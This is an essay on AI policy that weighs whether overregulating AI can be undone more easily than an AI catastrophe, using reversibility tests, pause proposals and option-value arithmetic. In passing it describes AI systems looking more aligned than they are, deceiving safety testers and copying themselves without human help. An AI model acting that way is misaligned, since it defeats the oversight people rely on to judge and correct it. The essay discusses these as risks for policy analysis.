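# Can Overregulation of AI Be Undone When an AI Catastrophe Cannot? Weighing the Two Errors

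## The two errors and the claim that only one can be undone

A government can make two errors in regulating artificial intelligence (AI). Overregulation restricts AI more than would be best given the actual risks, and underregulation restricts it less. In the worst case, underregulation leads to an AI catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control caused by AI systems. Many supporters of strict rules hold that the two errors are not equally serious, because a legislature can repeal a bad rule but nobody can reverse an extinction. Critics reply that bad rules are harder to remove than this argument suggests, and that much of the loss they cause is permanent even if they are repealed.

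In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) describes what underregulation might lead to at its worst. The developers of the first superintelligent machine ask it to solve a mathematical problem. The machine turns the solar system into a giant computer to calculate the answer, killing everyone, including the person who asked. Nobody in the story is malicious, but the developers get the goal wrong, and by the time the mistake shows, the machine is too powerful for anyone to correct it.

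A rule meant to be temporary can become permanent. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the German government announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy, which became part of a plan to close every nuclear plant in the country. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, treats the case as a warning for AI. Whether Germany was wrong to close its plants is a separate dispute, but the same sequence is easy to imagine for AI. Suppose the danger from AI was never real. Legislators impose a six-month halt on training large models and keep extending it because no company can prove its next model safe. A generation later, people still die of diseases that better models would have helped to cure.

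### What the rules would restrict

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Companies train these models with software that processes enormous amounts of text and other data on thousands of specialised chips, adjusting the model's internal numbers until its answers improve. Frontier training takes so much computing power that regulators can watch the physical chips it requires. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. People worried about extinction sometimes set a very low bar for it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *AGI Ruin* at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns against building superhuman AI, would call the problem solved if a powerful system left any survivors at all.

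A training pause, or moratorium, halts the training of new frontier models, with or without a date or condition for ending it. It need not affect existing models. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), a podcast episode from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Luisa Rodriguez points out that people could keep using ChatGPT exactly as they do today and researchers could keep studying it.

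Under a licensing rule, a developer must satisfy a regulator before it trains or releases each model, much as a drug company must satisfy the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The blogger Scott Alexander describes one such proposal, by David Manheim, in *Pause For Thought* (2023). Manheim's regulator would readily approve small models and trivial new uses of old ones, and would test frontier models for dangerous abilities, for instance by asking them to hack computers or spread copies of themselves. If the regulator demands proof of safety and nobody knows how to supply it, licensing stops training as completely as a moratorium would.

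The participants in the debate Alexander summarized all thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about what "pause" meant. Some meant a halt just before dangerous systems arrive, some a halt until a regulator is ready, and some a total stop. Nobody defended the simple six-month pause that thousands of people had called for in an open letter that year. Some of these proposed pauses would be much easier to end than others.

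### The argument for erring towards restriction

Set out as premises, the case for strict regulation runs as follows.

1. An AI catastrophe leaves nobody able to correct it. Either everybody is dead or the survivors no longer control what happens.
2. Overregulation leaves people alive and in charge, and they can amend or repeal the rule.
3. Nobody knows how dangerous frontier AI is, so nobody knows which of the two mistakes is nearer.
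4. Under that kind of doubt, it is better to risk the mistake that people can correct afterwards.
5. So, while the doubt lasts, governments should err towards restriction.

The claim that a catastrophe cannot be undone goes back at least to Bostrom's 2002 paper. He defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He distinguished such risks from endurable ones, such as wars, epidemics and the Chernobyl accident, from which humanity can recover. People learned to manage endurable risks by living through them and adjusting. "Our approach to existential risks cannot be one of trial-and-error", Bostrom wrote, because nobody could learn from the error. Managing them instead requires foresight and a willingness to accept the burdens of prevention before anything has gone wrong.

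Bostrom also classed stifling cultural eras such as the "dark ages" as endurable, even if they are worldwide, provided they eventually pass. A supporter of restriction can use that classification to argue that a century of too much caution would be bad but people would recover. The critics dispute whether such a period would end.

Yudkowsky applies the same idea to engineering. He argues that developers can learn from weaker systems whose failures people survive, but that at some point somebody will run a system that would kill everyone if it were misaligned, and alignment has to hold on that "first critical try". He thinks that with unlimited retries, people would discover within a hundred years which ideas work. He also doubts that developers can learn much about strong systems from good behaviour in weak ones, because some problems, such as a system deliberately looking more aligned than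 it is, may not appear until the system is already dangerous.

The more suddenly capabilities grow, the more depends on a single attempt. Alexander notes that gradual progress gives developers relatively simple systems to debug before they build more capable ones. Yudkowsky's position also supports ordinary regulation less than it first appears to. According to MIRI's list, if all the powerful actors hold back together, they only postpone the deadline, because chips and algorithms keep improving until weaker actors can build the same thing. On that view, a modest restriction can also be a mistake that risks catastrophe.

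Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, put the case more bluntly in November. She calls the stakes of overregulation "minuscule" compared with those of underregulation, and she thinks that if people stopped AI development, there would be little risk of it staying stopped for an extremely long time. She compares the opposite worry to that of a person on fire who refuses to let anyone put it out, for fear of never getting warm again. Her claim about the size of the stakes is separate from her claim about permanence. Somebody convinced that extinction is incomparably worse than stagnation might accept even a permanent restriction, but anyone who accepts restriction because it is temporary needs to show that it would be repealed. Grace describes her points as quickly written, and her analogy expresses an intuition rather than providing evidence about how long restrictions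 last.

Taken literally, the preference for correctable mistakes forbids too much. Before the first atomic test, some people feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom counts this as an existential risk at the time, even though it turned out to be physically impossible, because people have to decide based on what they know. A government that banned everything with an imaginable path to extinction would always find more to ban. Bostrom warns that strong versions of the precautionary principle, such as those based on who bears the burden of proof, easily become simplistic. So anyone using the argument has to say that the chance of catastrophe is high enough to take seriously, and have some idea of what society would lose through the restriction.

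Alexander reports a further argument, meant for people who expect regulators to do the job badly. Its proponents say that regulation "fails in a predictable direction". It usually stops the bad things, but it stops good things as well. He gives three examples. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, founded in 1975, has overseen no major accident and almost no new plants. The FDA approves mostly safe and effective drugs, but by his account its delays kill hundreds of thousands of people. San Francisco's housing regulators prevent most bad housing by allowing very little housing of any kind. He expects AI regulation to follow the same pattern, with overcautious regulators, a drastic slowdown and safe systems. That would be a bad outcome if the worst AI can do is send more spam, but perhaps an acceptable one if AI can destroy the world.

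The nuclear record is more complicated than this. A reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979, four years after the commission began work, and dozens of reactors that were already planned or under construction started up after 1975. Alexander also says an AI regulator could fail to stop a dangerous system, because the system might deceive its testers or be powerful enough to do harm during the test.

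His examples also bear on repeal. He remarks that nobody a hundred years ago would have believed California could effectively ban building houses without a hypercompetent police state. If regulators have erred on the side of refusal for decades, that is some evidence that refusal is safe, but it is equally evidence that people don't reliably correct the error.

### The reply

The critics' case also works as a set of premises.

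1. Restrictions often outlive the reasons for them, because officials, companies and voters come to rely on them or are afraid to remove them.
2. Some losses outlast the restriction. Repeal does not revive people who died waiting for a treatment, and it does not by itself bring back a dispersed workforce or investors who have gone elsewhere.
3. If people learn about AI mainly by building and using it, a restriction can stop the learning that would show whether anybody needed it.
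4. So overregulation may be only partly reversible, and a government that restricts AI until the doubt clears may be keeping the doubt alive.

The point about learning weakens the original argument most. A government that follows that argument keeps its restriction while it is unsure. If the restriction prevents people from gathering the evidence that would resolve the uncertainty, a temporary measure can become permanent without anyone acting in bad faith.

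Barnett estimates a 10 to 50 per cent chance that society will impose open-ended restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years, and he doubts that anyone could sustain them for more than a few decades without a global police state. In the debate that Alexander covered, Nora Belrose argued that alignment researchers need advanced models to experiment on, and that the decision to lift a pause would become a culture war that had little to do with the state of the research. The economist Robin Hanson, in *This Time Is Always Different* (2026), says that committees with the power to delay a change have typically blocked it indefinitely, and that people would learn little about AI during a pause because most of what they know comes from experience with it. In *The Value of Waiting* (2025), Will Rinehart treats the power to regulate as a real option, the finance term for the right,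 but not the obligation, to make a hard-to-reverse decision later. He concludes that legislators lose something valuable when they pass AI bills early.

Supporters of a pause want developers to wait, while Rinehart wants legislators to. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, gives a reason for legislators to wait: legal mistakes "once made are not easily corrected", and rules based on the computing power of today's models may end up governing quite different ones.

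Other writers argue about timing. *Radical Optionality*, a policy paper, recommends that governments avoid overregulation in the short term while they build the ability to regulate competently later. *AI pause the case for ASAP* questions the reasons given by people who want a pause at some point but not yet, a group its author often meets. One of those reasons is that better models would help safety research during the pause.

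Even if every premise of the reply is true, overregulation is still not as bad as extinction, because people who have been too cautious can recover some of what they lost. To show that the two are equally bad, a critic would have to argue that the loss from overregulation is large enough, and a few do. The pseudonymous forum writer wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk, and that a pause would probably bring on an AI winter, a long slump in investment from which the field would struggle to restart. The first claim is compatible with Bostrom's own classification. He counts as existential any future in which human life continues but humanity's potential to develop is permanently thwarted, and a truly permanent ban might qualify.

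Alexander puts the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20 per cent, and the chance that a world without AI is dead or in steep decline within a hundred years at more than 50 per cent. These are one writer's guesses, and they are not directly comparable because the larger figure combines extinction with decline. He still thinks that short, carefully tailored pauses could help. But anyone who treats a halt as the safe option has to address the dangers that AI might have helped to avert.

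### Why the question is practical now

Both developers and governments have now halted some AI work. OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its model Astra was extremely good at hacking. It then released Astra, although according to 80,000 Hours, testers had said they could not tell whether it was safe. In June 2026 the US government halted Anthropic's Claude Fable, reportedly through export controls. The pause advocate Liron Shapira, in *Why I'm Happy the US Government BANNED Claude Fable*, thought the rationale was boneheaded but welcomed the precedent. Governments have not agreed to go further, and Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* relays the standard objection that the United States and China fear falling behind each other too much to sustain a pause.

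A fair comparison of the two errors has to answer several questions, in roughly this order:

1. How far can people undo each bad outcome, from a rule that lasts a few months to extinction?
2. What is it worth to put off a step that nobody can take back, if knowledge may arrive in the meantime?
3. Does that knowledge come with time, or only from building and using AI, and would slowing frontier AI also slow the research that could make it safe?
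4. How likely is a government to lift a restriction once the reasons for it have gone?
5. How much of the lost benefit do people recover when it does?
6. Would anybody notice either mistake soon enough to act?
7. What do the answers, taken together, support for each particular kind of restriction?

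## Grading how far each bad outcome can be undone

The argument for erring towards restriction treats extinction as irreversible and bad laws as reversible. Much of what AI policy might bring about is only partly reversible. A government can repeal a ban on training large models, but it can't bring back people who died waiting for a discovery during the ban. It can order a company to delete a dangerous model, but it may never find out whether somebody kept a copy.

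### What "irreversible" means

In a trivial sense every act is irreversible, because time runs only one way. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) gives the example of a man who plays tennis for an afternoon when he could have worked, and can never get that afternoon back. Another of the paper's examples is closer to AI policy. If officials delay an oil project in Alaska for five years, people who needed the oil in those years go without it, even if the drilling goes ahead afterwards.

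Matthew Barnett has used the same point against the case for waiting on AI. He argues that all actions are irreversible in a sense, and that large changes tend to be less reversible than small ones, so a policy of putting off irreversible steps amounts to putting off large changes. He asks whether it would have been good to delay the industrial revolution to keep options open. One answer is that people at the time might have been right to be cautious, even though things went well. Still, the example shows that calling an outcome irreversible is a weak argument against it unless one also explains what people would lose and why it matters that they could not get it back.

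Sunstein thinks that people who worry about irreversible harm usually have one of two losses in mind. One is the loss of an option. He compares having such an option to owning land with gold that is too expensive to mine. The owner pays for the chance to mine it if mining becomes cheaper, but may never do so. The option is worth buying only if its price is low enough. The other loss is of something irreplaceable, such as a species. People who mourn an extinct species do not think a cheque for its estimated value would make up for the loss. Sunstein adds that irreplaceable does not mean infinitely valuable, since parents take some precautions to protect their children and decline others.

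Human extinction is a loss of both kinds, since it closes every option and destroys something with no substitute. People can put a price on most of the costs of a bad statute. But a person who dies because a treatment came a year late is also irreplaceable, so either error can cause the second kind of loss. Sunstein found that environmental policy also involves irreversible losses on both sides. Cutting the use of fossil fuels may lead a country to build nuclear plants, which carry irreversible risks, and nobody can recover the money spent on cutting emissions. He concludes that regulators are often dealing with "irreversibilities, not irreversibility".

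Permanence makes a serious harm worse, but a permanent harm can also be minor. Losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible, as Sunstein points out, but few people would think it calls for a special principle to prevent it.

Part of the confusion arises because "irreversible" has several technical meanings. In *The Concept of Irreversibility* (2007), the philosopher Neil Manson separates a thermodynamic, a medical and an economic sense, and asks whether each only describes an event or also judges it. A physicist who calls the mixing of milk into tea irreversible is only describing it. A doctor who calls brain damage irreversible means that no treatment would repair it, and assumes that repair would be good. For an economist, an investment is irreversible if the investor could not get the money back by selling up. People arguing about AI switch between all three senses. Copying a file across the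 internet is irreversible in something like the physicist's sense, and closing a chip factory during a pause is irreversible in the economist's.

### A test with four questions

Sunstein suggests treating reversibility as a matter of degree and asking how much it would take to undo a harm. Even lost forests, for example, can grow back. Four questions turn this suggestion into a rough test.

1. Can anyone restore the earlier state?
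2. How much of it would come back?
3. How long would that take?
4. Does anyone survive who is able and willing to do it?

The second question is needed because partial repair is common. According to *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018), a loss can count as irreparable even when people can do something about it, if what they can do is not enough or if outsiders could never know whether it was enough. The third question matters because some people will not live to see the repair.

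The fourth question separates extinction from every other outcome, but it also covers whether people would be willing to undo the outcome. Sunstein discusses an opinion by Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, on government projects that go ahead without a proper environmental review. Breyer thought an injunction might be needed early, because officials have an instinct not to tear down what they have built. They could demolish a half-finished road, but they rarely do. People could be just as reluctant to close a licensing agency with a thousand staff, or to remove AI from an economy that has come to depend on it.

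The table applies the test to eight outcomes. The answers are rough judgements, and people could reasonably dispute most of those in the middle rows.

| Outcome | Can anyone restore the earlier state? | How much would come back? | How long would it take? | Is anyone left who can and would do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | No | Nothing | Never | Nobody |
| Permanent loss of human control | No, by definition | Nothing | Never | Survivors may want to but cannot |
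| Public release of a dangerous model's weights | No, because nobody can recall every copy | Some safety, through control of chips and better defences | Years, if ever | Governments, with limited means |
| Economic dependence on AI | Yes, at a price | Most functions, though some skills and firms would be gone | Years to decades | Governments can, but voters may refuse |
| A year of delayed progress | The technology, yes; the year, no | Nearly everything for later users, nothing for those who died | About a year, or less if developers catch up | Developers, who would be eager |
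| A repealable statute | Yes | The old legal position, and part of what the law cost | Months to pass a repeal, perhaps decades to win a majority | A legislature can, but may not want to |
| Permanent technological stagnation | No, by definition | Nothing | Never | People survive but no longer can or want to |
| A global enforcement regime | Yes, if the regime falls | Institutions, but perhaps not trust | Decades or more | Citizens may want to, but the regime would resist |

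Loss of control and stagnation get the worst possible grades partly because both are defined as permanent. A temporary loss of control, in which engineers regain command of a system after a month, would get a much less severe grade, and so would a temporary stagnation. Comparing a permanent version of one mistake with a temporary version of the other is therefore not useful. The hard part is estimating how likely a temporary loss of control or a temporary stagnation is to become permanent.

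### What governments could lose by waiting

In *The Closing Window*, the MIRI researcher Peter Barnett (2026) grades part of the underregulation side in more detail. (He is not the Matthew Barnett who wrote about indefinite pauses.) He asks what might stop governments from halting AI later if they decided they had to, and leaves aside whether they should halt it now.

He starts from a plan for a halt in which governments would prohibit training runs above a certain amount of computing power and gather all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. They would also track newly made chips, restrict some research, and let rival states verify that they were complying. People could keep running existing models. He then lists 15 developments that would make this plan harder or impossible to carry out, and grades four as reversible, six as difficult to reverse and five as almost impossible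 to reverse.

Three of the four reversible developments are political: AI companies gain too much influence, states refuse to let inspectors in, or nobody is prepared to enforce the rules. Leaders can change their minds about inspectors, for example. The fourth is that somebody finds a way to fool the monitoring of chips. All five of the developments that are nearly impossible to reverse concern knowledge or software, and leaders cannot make engineers forget a training method.

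The spread of AI chips is an intermediate case. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, and most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, so inspectors could find it. A small number of factories make virtually all the best chips. But smuggling and ordinary sales to small buyers would disperse them, and states that expected a ban might build up secret stockpiles beforehand. Peter Barnett grades losing track of existing chips as difficult to reverse, although he also writes that very wide proliferation might be effectively irreversible. The lower grade seems easier to defend because chips wear out and go out of date, so a government that controlled new production would presumably regain some control over the total supply each year.

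The Chip Security Act, which was before the US Congress in April, is meant to stop chips from reaching China illegally. But controls on chips and hardware alone will not prevent China from developing advanced AI further, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). A lasting halt would therefore need China's agreement as well as a chip shortage there.

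Algorithmic progress is harder to deal with. Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computing power, and Peter Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. If a dangerous model needed 100,000 chips today, a training run of the same length would need only ten after about eight years at the slower rate, or a little over two years at the faster one. This assumes that the trend continues, which it might not do under a ban. But it shows why regulators would have to keep lowering any limit on computing power, until it eventually covered machines that people have at home.

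Peter Barnett thinks that training a dangerous model cannot be cleanly reversed, even if the company never releases it. Training leaves many copies of the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it does, on many different chips. The weights of the top open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive. A government could delete every copy it knew of and still be unable to prove to a rival that none remained. If the weights reach the public, a cluster of a few chips can run them. Barnett also considers the release of a model that can acquire computers and copy itself without human help. A report from the research organisation RAND considered fighting such a system with electromagnetic pulses or by shutting down the internet, but he doubts that even those measures would be sure to work.

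His grades depend on a broad definition of danger. He counts a model as "catastrophically dangerous" if it could cause a catastrophe directly, if it could substantially help to develop another model that could, or if somebody could modify it to do either. On that definition, building a system that is good at AI research may be an irreversible step well before any system could kill people, and developers are deliberately building such systems. A narrower definition would put the irreversible step later.

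Peter Barnett gives no probabilities, and he admits that nobody knows how many stray chips would be too many or how to recognise a point of no return in advance. He takes this uncertainty as a reason to act early, and recommends tracking chips, keeping their production concentrated, developing ways to monitor them, requiring companies to report on their models' abilities, and starting talks between the United States and China. He describes these measures as relatively cheap, and they do not amount to a halt.

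A critic of restriction can object that building the capacity to halt AI makes a halt too easy. Peter Barnett himself writes that governments would need largely the same infrastructure to steer or slow AI as to halt it. Once inspectors know where every chip is, a legislature can stop AI development within days, for good reasons or bad. Barnett grades how reversible it would be for governments to lose that power, but not how reversible a halt would be. The lack of a visible point of no return is also a difficulty for both sides, because nobody can say in advance when a temporary halt will become permanent.

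### Three routes to an indefinite pause

Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* describes three ways a halt could become indefinite, a possibility Peter Barnett leaves out. Governments could pass an open-ended ban because people fear AI as they now fear human cloning. They could impose a temporary halt and keep extending it, as happened with the German nuclear moratorium. Or they could keep AI legal but make the rules so strict that nobody can comply. Matthew Barnett thinks this is roughly what happened to nuclear power in the United States, where capacity has been almost flat since 1990.

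He expects the ban to be extended by default. If regulators require proof that a model is safe, and the worry is that models may hide their intentions, he does not see how anyone could provide that proof in six months, and he doubts they could in decades. Hardware would keep improving during the ban, so lifting it might lead to a sudden jump in abilities, and fear of that jump would be a reason to keep the ban. By then, other groups would also support the ban, such as workers who expect AI to take their jobs.

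His estimate of 10 to 50 per cent is for open-ended restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years. Such restrictions need not last forever. He defines advanced AI as systems that can do nearly all human intellectual work for less than $25 an hour. A ten-year delay would be a very large loss if such systems would have been safe, but it still belongs with the year of delay and the repealable statute in the table, far from extinction. His range is wide, and he does not derive it from a count of past cases.

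Peter Barnett and Matthew Barnett both rely on the fact that training is getting cheaper. Peter Barnett concludes that governments will lose the ability to restrain AI unless they prepare now, while Matthew Barnett concludes that a ban would have to become harsher every year to keep working. If both are right about costs, an indefinite pause has three possible endings: governments lift it, people evade it until it fails, or the authorities become powerful enough to prevent evasion. Evasion would end overregulation without a repeal, but it would also bring back the danger, possibly in the hands of people who had already shown that they ignore safety rules.

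### Would enforcement require a police state?

Matthew Barnett argues that governments have been unable to get rid of tax havens because a small country can get rich by refusing to cooperate. He expects the rewards for breaking an AI ban to be much greater, so he thinks a lasting ban would probably need a world government, and perhaps wars against countries that refused to join it.

The price of computing has halved every two or three years since 1945. He calculates that if a worldwide ban made hardware eleven times as expensive, about a decade of ordinary progress could cancel the increase. He estimated in 2023 that the computing power eventually needed to train a human-level system would cost around $1 million at that year's prices. Small experiments and published papers drive much of the progress in algorithms, so stopping that progress would mean policing what researchers say to one another.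 He quotes a scenario of Bostrom's in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a collar fitted with cameras and microphones, and officers watch the feeds around the clock.

A regime like that might do damage that outlasts it. Barnett points to Germany, where differences in political culture between east and west have persisted since reunification in 1990. Nora Belrose shares his concern and argues that the global government needed to enforce a ban would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny, which she counts as an existential catastrophe. As a separate objection, she doubts that governments could ever agree on an effective worldwide pause.

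Peter Barnett's paper, from the other side of the debate, gives this argument some support. He says a halt of more than a few months would probably need some restrictions on research, and mentions tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. Regular interviews with a fairly small group of specialists are much less intrusive than making everybody wear a collar. But he is describing the early stage of a ban, when training still takes huge data centres.

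A commenter on *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues that states and their citizens would almost certainly give up a pause rather than accept totalitarianism, so campaigning for a pause adds very little to that risk. Someone replied in the same discussion that about 26 per cent of the world's population already lives in closed autocracies, and that several of the most powerful states of the last century were totalitarian. These facts show that tyranny is common, but not that banning one technology leads to it.

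Regulation can stifle one field while the rest of society carries on much as before. American nuclear power, Matthew Barnett's own example of a de facto ban, stagnated without a police state, a world government or an end to progress in other industries. This can work because innovation needs investors, specialists and customers in the same place, and most of them will move to another field if the law makes theirs unprofitable. If frontier training became illegal, many AI researchers would also move, and algorithms would improve more slowly than in the boom years from which Barnett takes his figures for falling costs.

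The nuclear comparison has limits. Unlike a reactor, an AI model can be copied onto a portable drive. Barnett also thinks AI might make a country richer than the rest of the world combined, which no country expected of reactors. Because the nuclear example covers only a few decades, it makes it plausible that ordinary institutions could hold back AI for a generation, but it is much weaker evidence that they could do so for centuries.

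Other critics say that Matthew Barnett is attacking a different proposal from theirs. They argue that a brief or conditional pause has an end, and that a government can sustain it by putting inspectors in the big data centres. Another commenter compares this to banning nuclear weapons tests while letting laboratories continue the research that reactors need, and says it is foolhardy to go without a stop button just because nobody may ever press it. Barnett grants much of this. He is unsure about brief pauses and open to licensing and compulsory liability insurance for AI companies. But he insists that many people have publicly asked for an indefinite pause, and that a brief one might become indefinite.

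A pause that is easy to lift also has a disadvantage. Sunstein notes that people sometimes find it worthwhile to give up flexibility, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast. A government that could end its pause overnight would find it hard to resist pressure from its own companies, and its rivals would have little reason to believe it would keep to the pause.

### Stagnation as an existential catastrophe

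If a regime held back AI forever, the result might count as an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition. Building on this idea, Matthew Barnett suggests that people living under a stable world government might, over centuries, come to see stasis as natural and desirable. Eventually a disaster unrelated to AI could kill everyone, when better technology might have saved them. Barnett does not consider this outcome particularly plausible, but he finds it paradoxical that people who care above all about humanity's long-term potential would risk it.

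Someone who judges outcomes by their effects over the very long run can accept a long delay much more easily than a permanent one. Barnett reports a calculation of Bostrom's in which a delay of over ten million years could be worthwhile if it cut existential risk by one percentage point. The calculation assumes that two colonised galaxies are twice as good as one, that replacing everyone alive today with other people would be no great loss, and that benefits in the distant future count as much as benefits now. It also assumes that the civilisation after the delay would be as good as the one people could build today. Barnett doubts all of these assumptions, particularly the last. If human values are fragile enough for AI training to spoil them, he argues, a million years of cultural change could too.

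The table does not show that stagnation, unlike extinction, has to be maintained. A ban lasts only if every new generation of voters, officials and rulers keeps it. If each 25-year generation has a 5 per cent chance of lifting the ban, the chance that it is still in force after a thousand years is about 13 per cent. If the figure for each generation is 20 per cent, that chance is close to zero. This calculation assumes that every generation is equally likely to lift the ban, and Barnett's story about people growing used to stasis is a reason to doubt that. Even so, a supporter of the stagnation argument has to explain why the chance of repeal would fall almost to nothing and stay there.

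### Where the asymmetry holds and where it narrows

The original argument holds at the extremes. Extinction gets the worst answer to all four questions, while a statute in one country leaves a working legislature that can repeal it. Matthew Barnett agrees that an AI catastrophe would be worse than a global police state if the catastrophe were clearly imminent, but he denies that anyone has shown that it is.

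The two worst cases differ much less in how far they can be undone. A worldwide regime that suppressed AI for centuries would leave people alive, but few of them might be both able and willing to change course. Loss of control over AI could look much the same to the people living through it. The regime would be easier to escape because its leaders are human and can die, quarrel or change their minds. But this is a difference of degree, and it supports restriction much less than the comparison between extinction and a repealable law does.

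The difference in reversibility is also smaller for ordinary mistakes. Most underregulation would not cause a catastrophe. If a legislature sets the rules for chatbots too loosely this year, it can tighten them next year, much as it could loosen rules that were too strict. Neither change would undo the harm people suffered in the meantime.

A mistake's grade also depends on how long it lasts. A one-year halt on the largest training runs would need inspectors at a limited number of sites, and most of the engineers would still be available when it ended. By its twentieth year, the same halt might have to cover small machines and published research, and few people would have recent experience of building a frontier model. Lax rules also become harder to correct, possibly all at once. A government can tighten them in any year until somebody trains a dangerous model, but after that no inspector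 can confirm that every copy has been deleted.

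## Calculating what it is worth to wait and learn

A government that holds back frontier AI can still decide to allow it later, but people go without the benefits in the meantime. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how likely the government is to learn something useful while it waits, and on whether it would act on what it learned. Economists developed a method for calculating this in the 1970s, for decisions about forests and roads.

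### Quasi-option value and real options

In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Claude Henry (1974) considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Planners who postpone the road can still build it later, but they cannot restore an old forest once it is gone. The usual way to evaluate such a project is to replace each unknown, such as how much Parisians will value the forest in thirty years, with its expected value, and then compare costs and benefits. Henry proved that planners who do this take the irreversible step too often, even if they are not averse to risk, because they ignore what they might learn about the forest's value by waiting.

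Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, drew the same conclusion about developing wild land. They called the missing item quasi-option value, the extra value of keeping a choice open that comes from expecting to learn before choosing. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) compares it to a tax on development, since a planner who overlooked future information would still decide correctly if the project were taxed by that amount. The OECD stresses that irreversibility and uncertainty create this value only if people also have an opportunity to learn.

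Arrow and Fisher thought irreversibility makes a step less attractive by some amount, which planners should weigh along with everything else. They did not claim that people should always put off irreversible steps.

Other economists came to a similar idea from finance. Pindyck (1990) wrote in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* that with most business investments, the company cannot get its money back but can delay spending it. A company planning a factory therefore holds a real option, which it uses up by building. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck brought this approach to a wide audience in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. Their measure of an option's value differs from quasi-option value.

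Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, works out how the two are related. His definitions need four quantities, which can be labelled as follows.

- G is the value of going ahead now.
- W is the value of waiting, for people who will learn the truth before they choose again.
- U is the value of waiting, for people who will learn nothing.
- N is the value of never going ahead.

With "max" standing for the larger of two values, the measures are:

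- Net present value = G − N
- Quasi-option value = W − U
- Simple option value = U − N
- Dixit–Pindyck option value = max(G, W) − max(G, N)

W and U differ only in the order of two operations. Let v(x, θ) be the result if people choose x after the wait and the true state of the world is θ, and let E be the average over all states, weighted by their probabilities. If nothing of value happens during the wait itself, then

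W = E[max v(x, θ)] and U = max E[v(x, θ)],

where max now means taking the best available x. People who learn can make the best choice in each state. People who don't learn have to make one choice for all the states, based on the average. They can never do better that way, so quasi-option value is never negative.

### A two-period example

Suppose AI has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous (p = 0.1), and people could use it in two periods. If AI is safe, it brings a benefit of 10 in each period of use. If it is dangerous, using it at all causes a catastrophe with a loss (L) of 100 and brings no benefit. Waiting one period reveals whether AI is dangerous. A benefit counts the same in either period. A loss of only ten times one period's benefit is far too small to represent extinction, but it makes the decision close enough to show what could change it.

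Going ahead now is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8. Waiting and then learning the truth is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, because people then use AI in the second period only if it is safe. If people wait but learn nothing, going ahead in the second period is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, since only one period of benefit remains. They therefore don't go ahead and get 0, the same as if they had planned never to go ahead.

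The quasi-option value is therefore 9 − 0 = 9, and the Dixit–Pindyck value is max(8, 9) − max(8, 0) = 1. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. Quasi-option value, which Traeger describes as the value of learning for somebody who postpones, compares two groups who both wait, only one of which learns anything. The Dixit–Pindyck value, which Traeger describes as the net value of postponing for somebody who learns, compares people who may go ahead now or later with people who must go ahead now or never. Since the people with the now-or-never choice would go ahead and get 8, being allowed to wait is worth only 1 more. A supporter of a pause who gave 9 as the value of being allowed to wait would overstate it ninefold. The formula that links the two measures gives 9 + 0 − 8 = 1, where the zero is the simple option value.

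The advantage of 1 has a simple source. By going ahead one period early, people gain an expected benefit of 9 from that period and take on an expected loss of 10. They collect the second period's benefit either way if AI is safe, so it cancels out. In general, if b is the benefit per period, waiting wins when

pL > (1 − p)b.

With a loss of 100, that means any p above about 9.1 per cent.

If p falls to 5 per cent, going ahead is worth 14, waiting and learning 9.5, and waiting without learning 4.5. The quasi-option value is still 5, but waiting and learning is worth 4.5 less than going ahead. The economist A. M. Freeman argued that quasi-option value could be negative, and Fisher and Hanemann replied that he had confused it with the net benefit of preservation, which can be negative. Traeger's rule avoids this confusion: add the quasi-option value to the simple option value, and go ahead now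 only if the net present value is larger than the total. Here 14 exceeds 5 + 4.5, so waiting is a mistake, even though there is something to learn.

### If the government might not lift the restriction

So far the example assumes that a government lifts its restriction as soon as it learns that AI is safe, and that people then get the full benefit. Let r be the chance that it fails to lift the restriction when it should, and k the share of the benefit that people recover if it does. Waiting is then worth 9(1 − r)k. Going ahead is still worth 8, so waiting wins only if

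(1 − r)k > 8/9.

If people recover the whole benefit once the restriction is lifted (k = 1), an 11 per cent chance that it stays forever (r) is enough to cancel the advantage of waiting. If the government is certain to lift it, a permanent loss of 11 per cent of the benefit has the same effect. Smaller problems of both kinds add up. With r at 5 per cent and k at 95 per cent, waiting is worth 8.12, slightly more than not waiting. With r at 10 per cent and the same k, it is worth about 7.7, which is less than not waiting.

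Waiting may also fail to reveal the truth. If q is the chance that it does, waiting is worth 9q(1 − r)k, because people who learn nothing stay out and get 0. In this example, an 80 per cent chance of learning the truth would not be enough to justify waiting, even with a perfect repeal and a full recovery.

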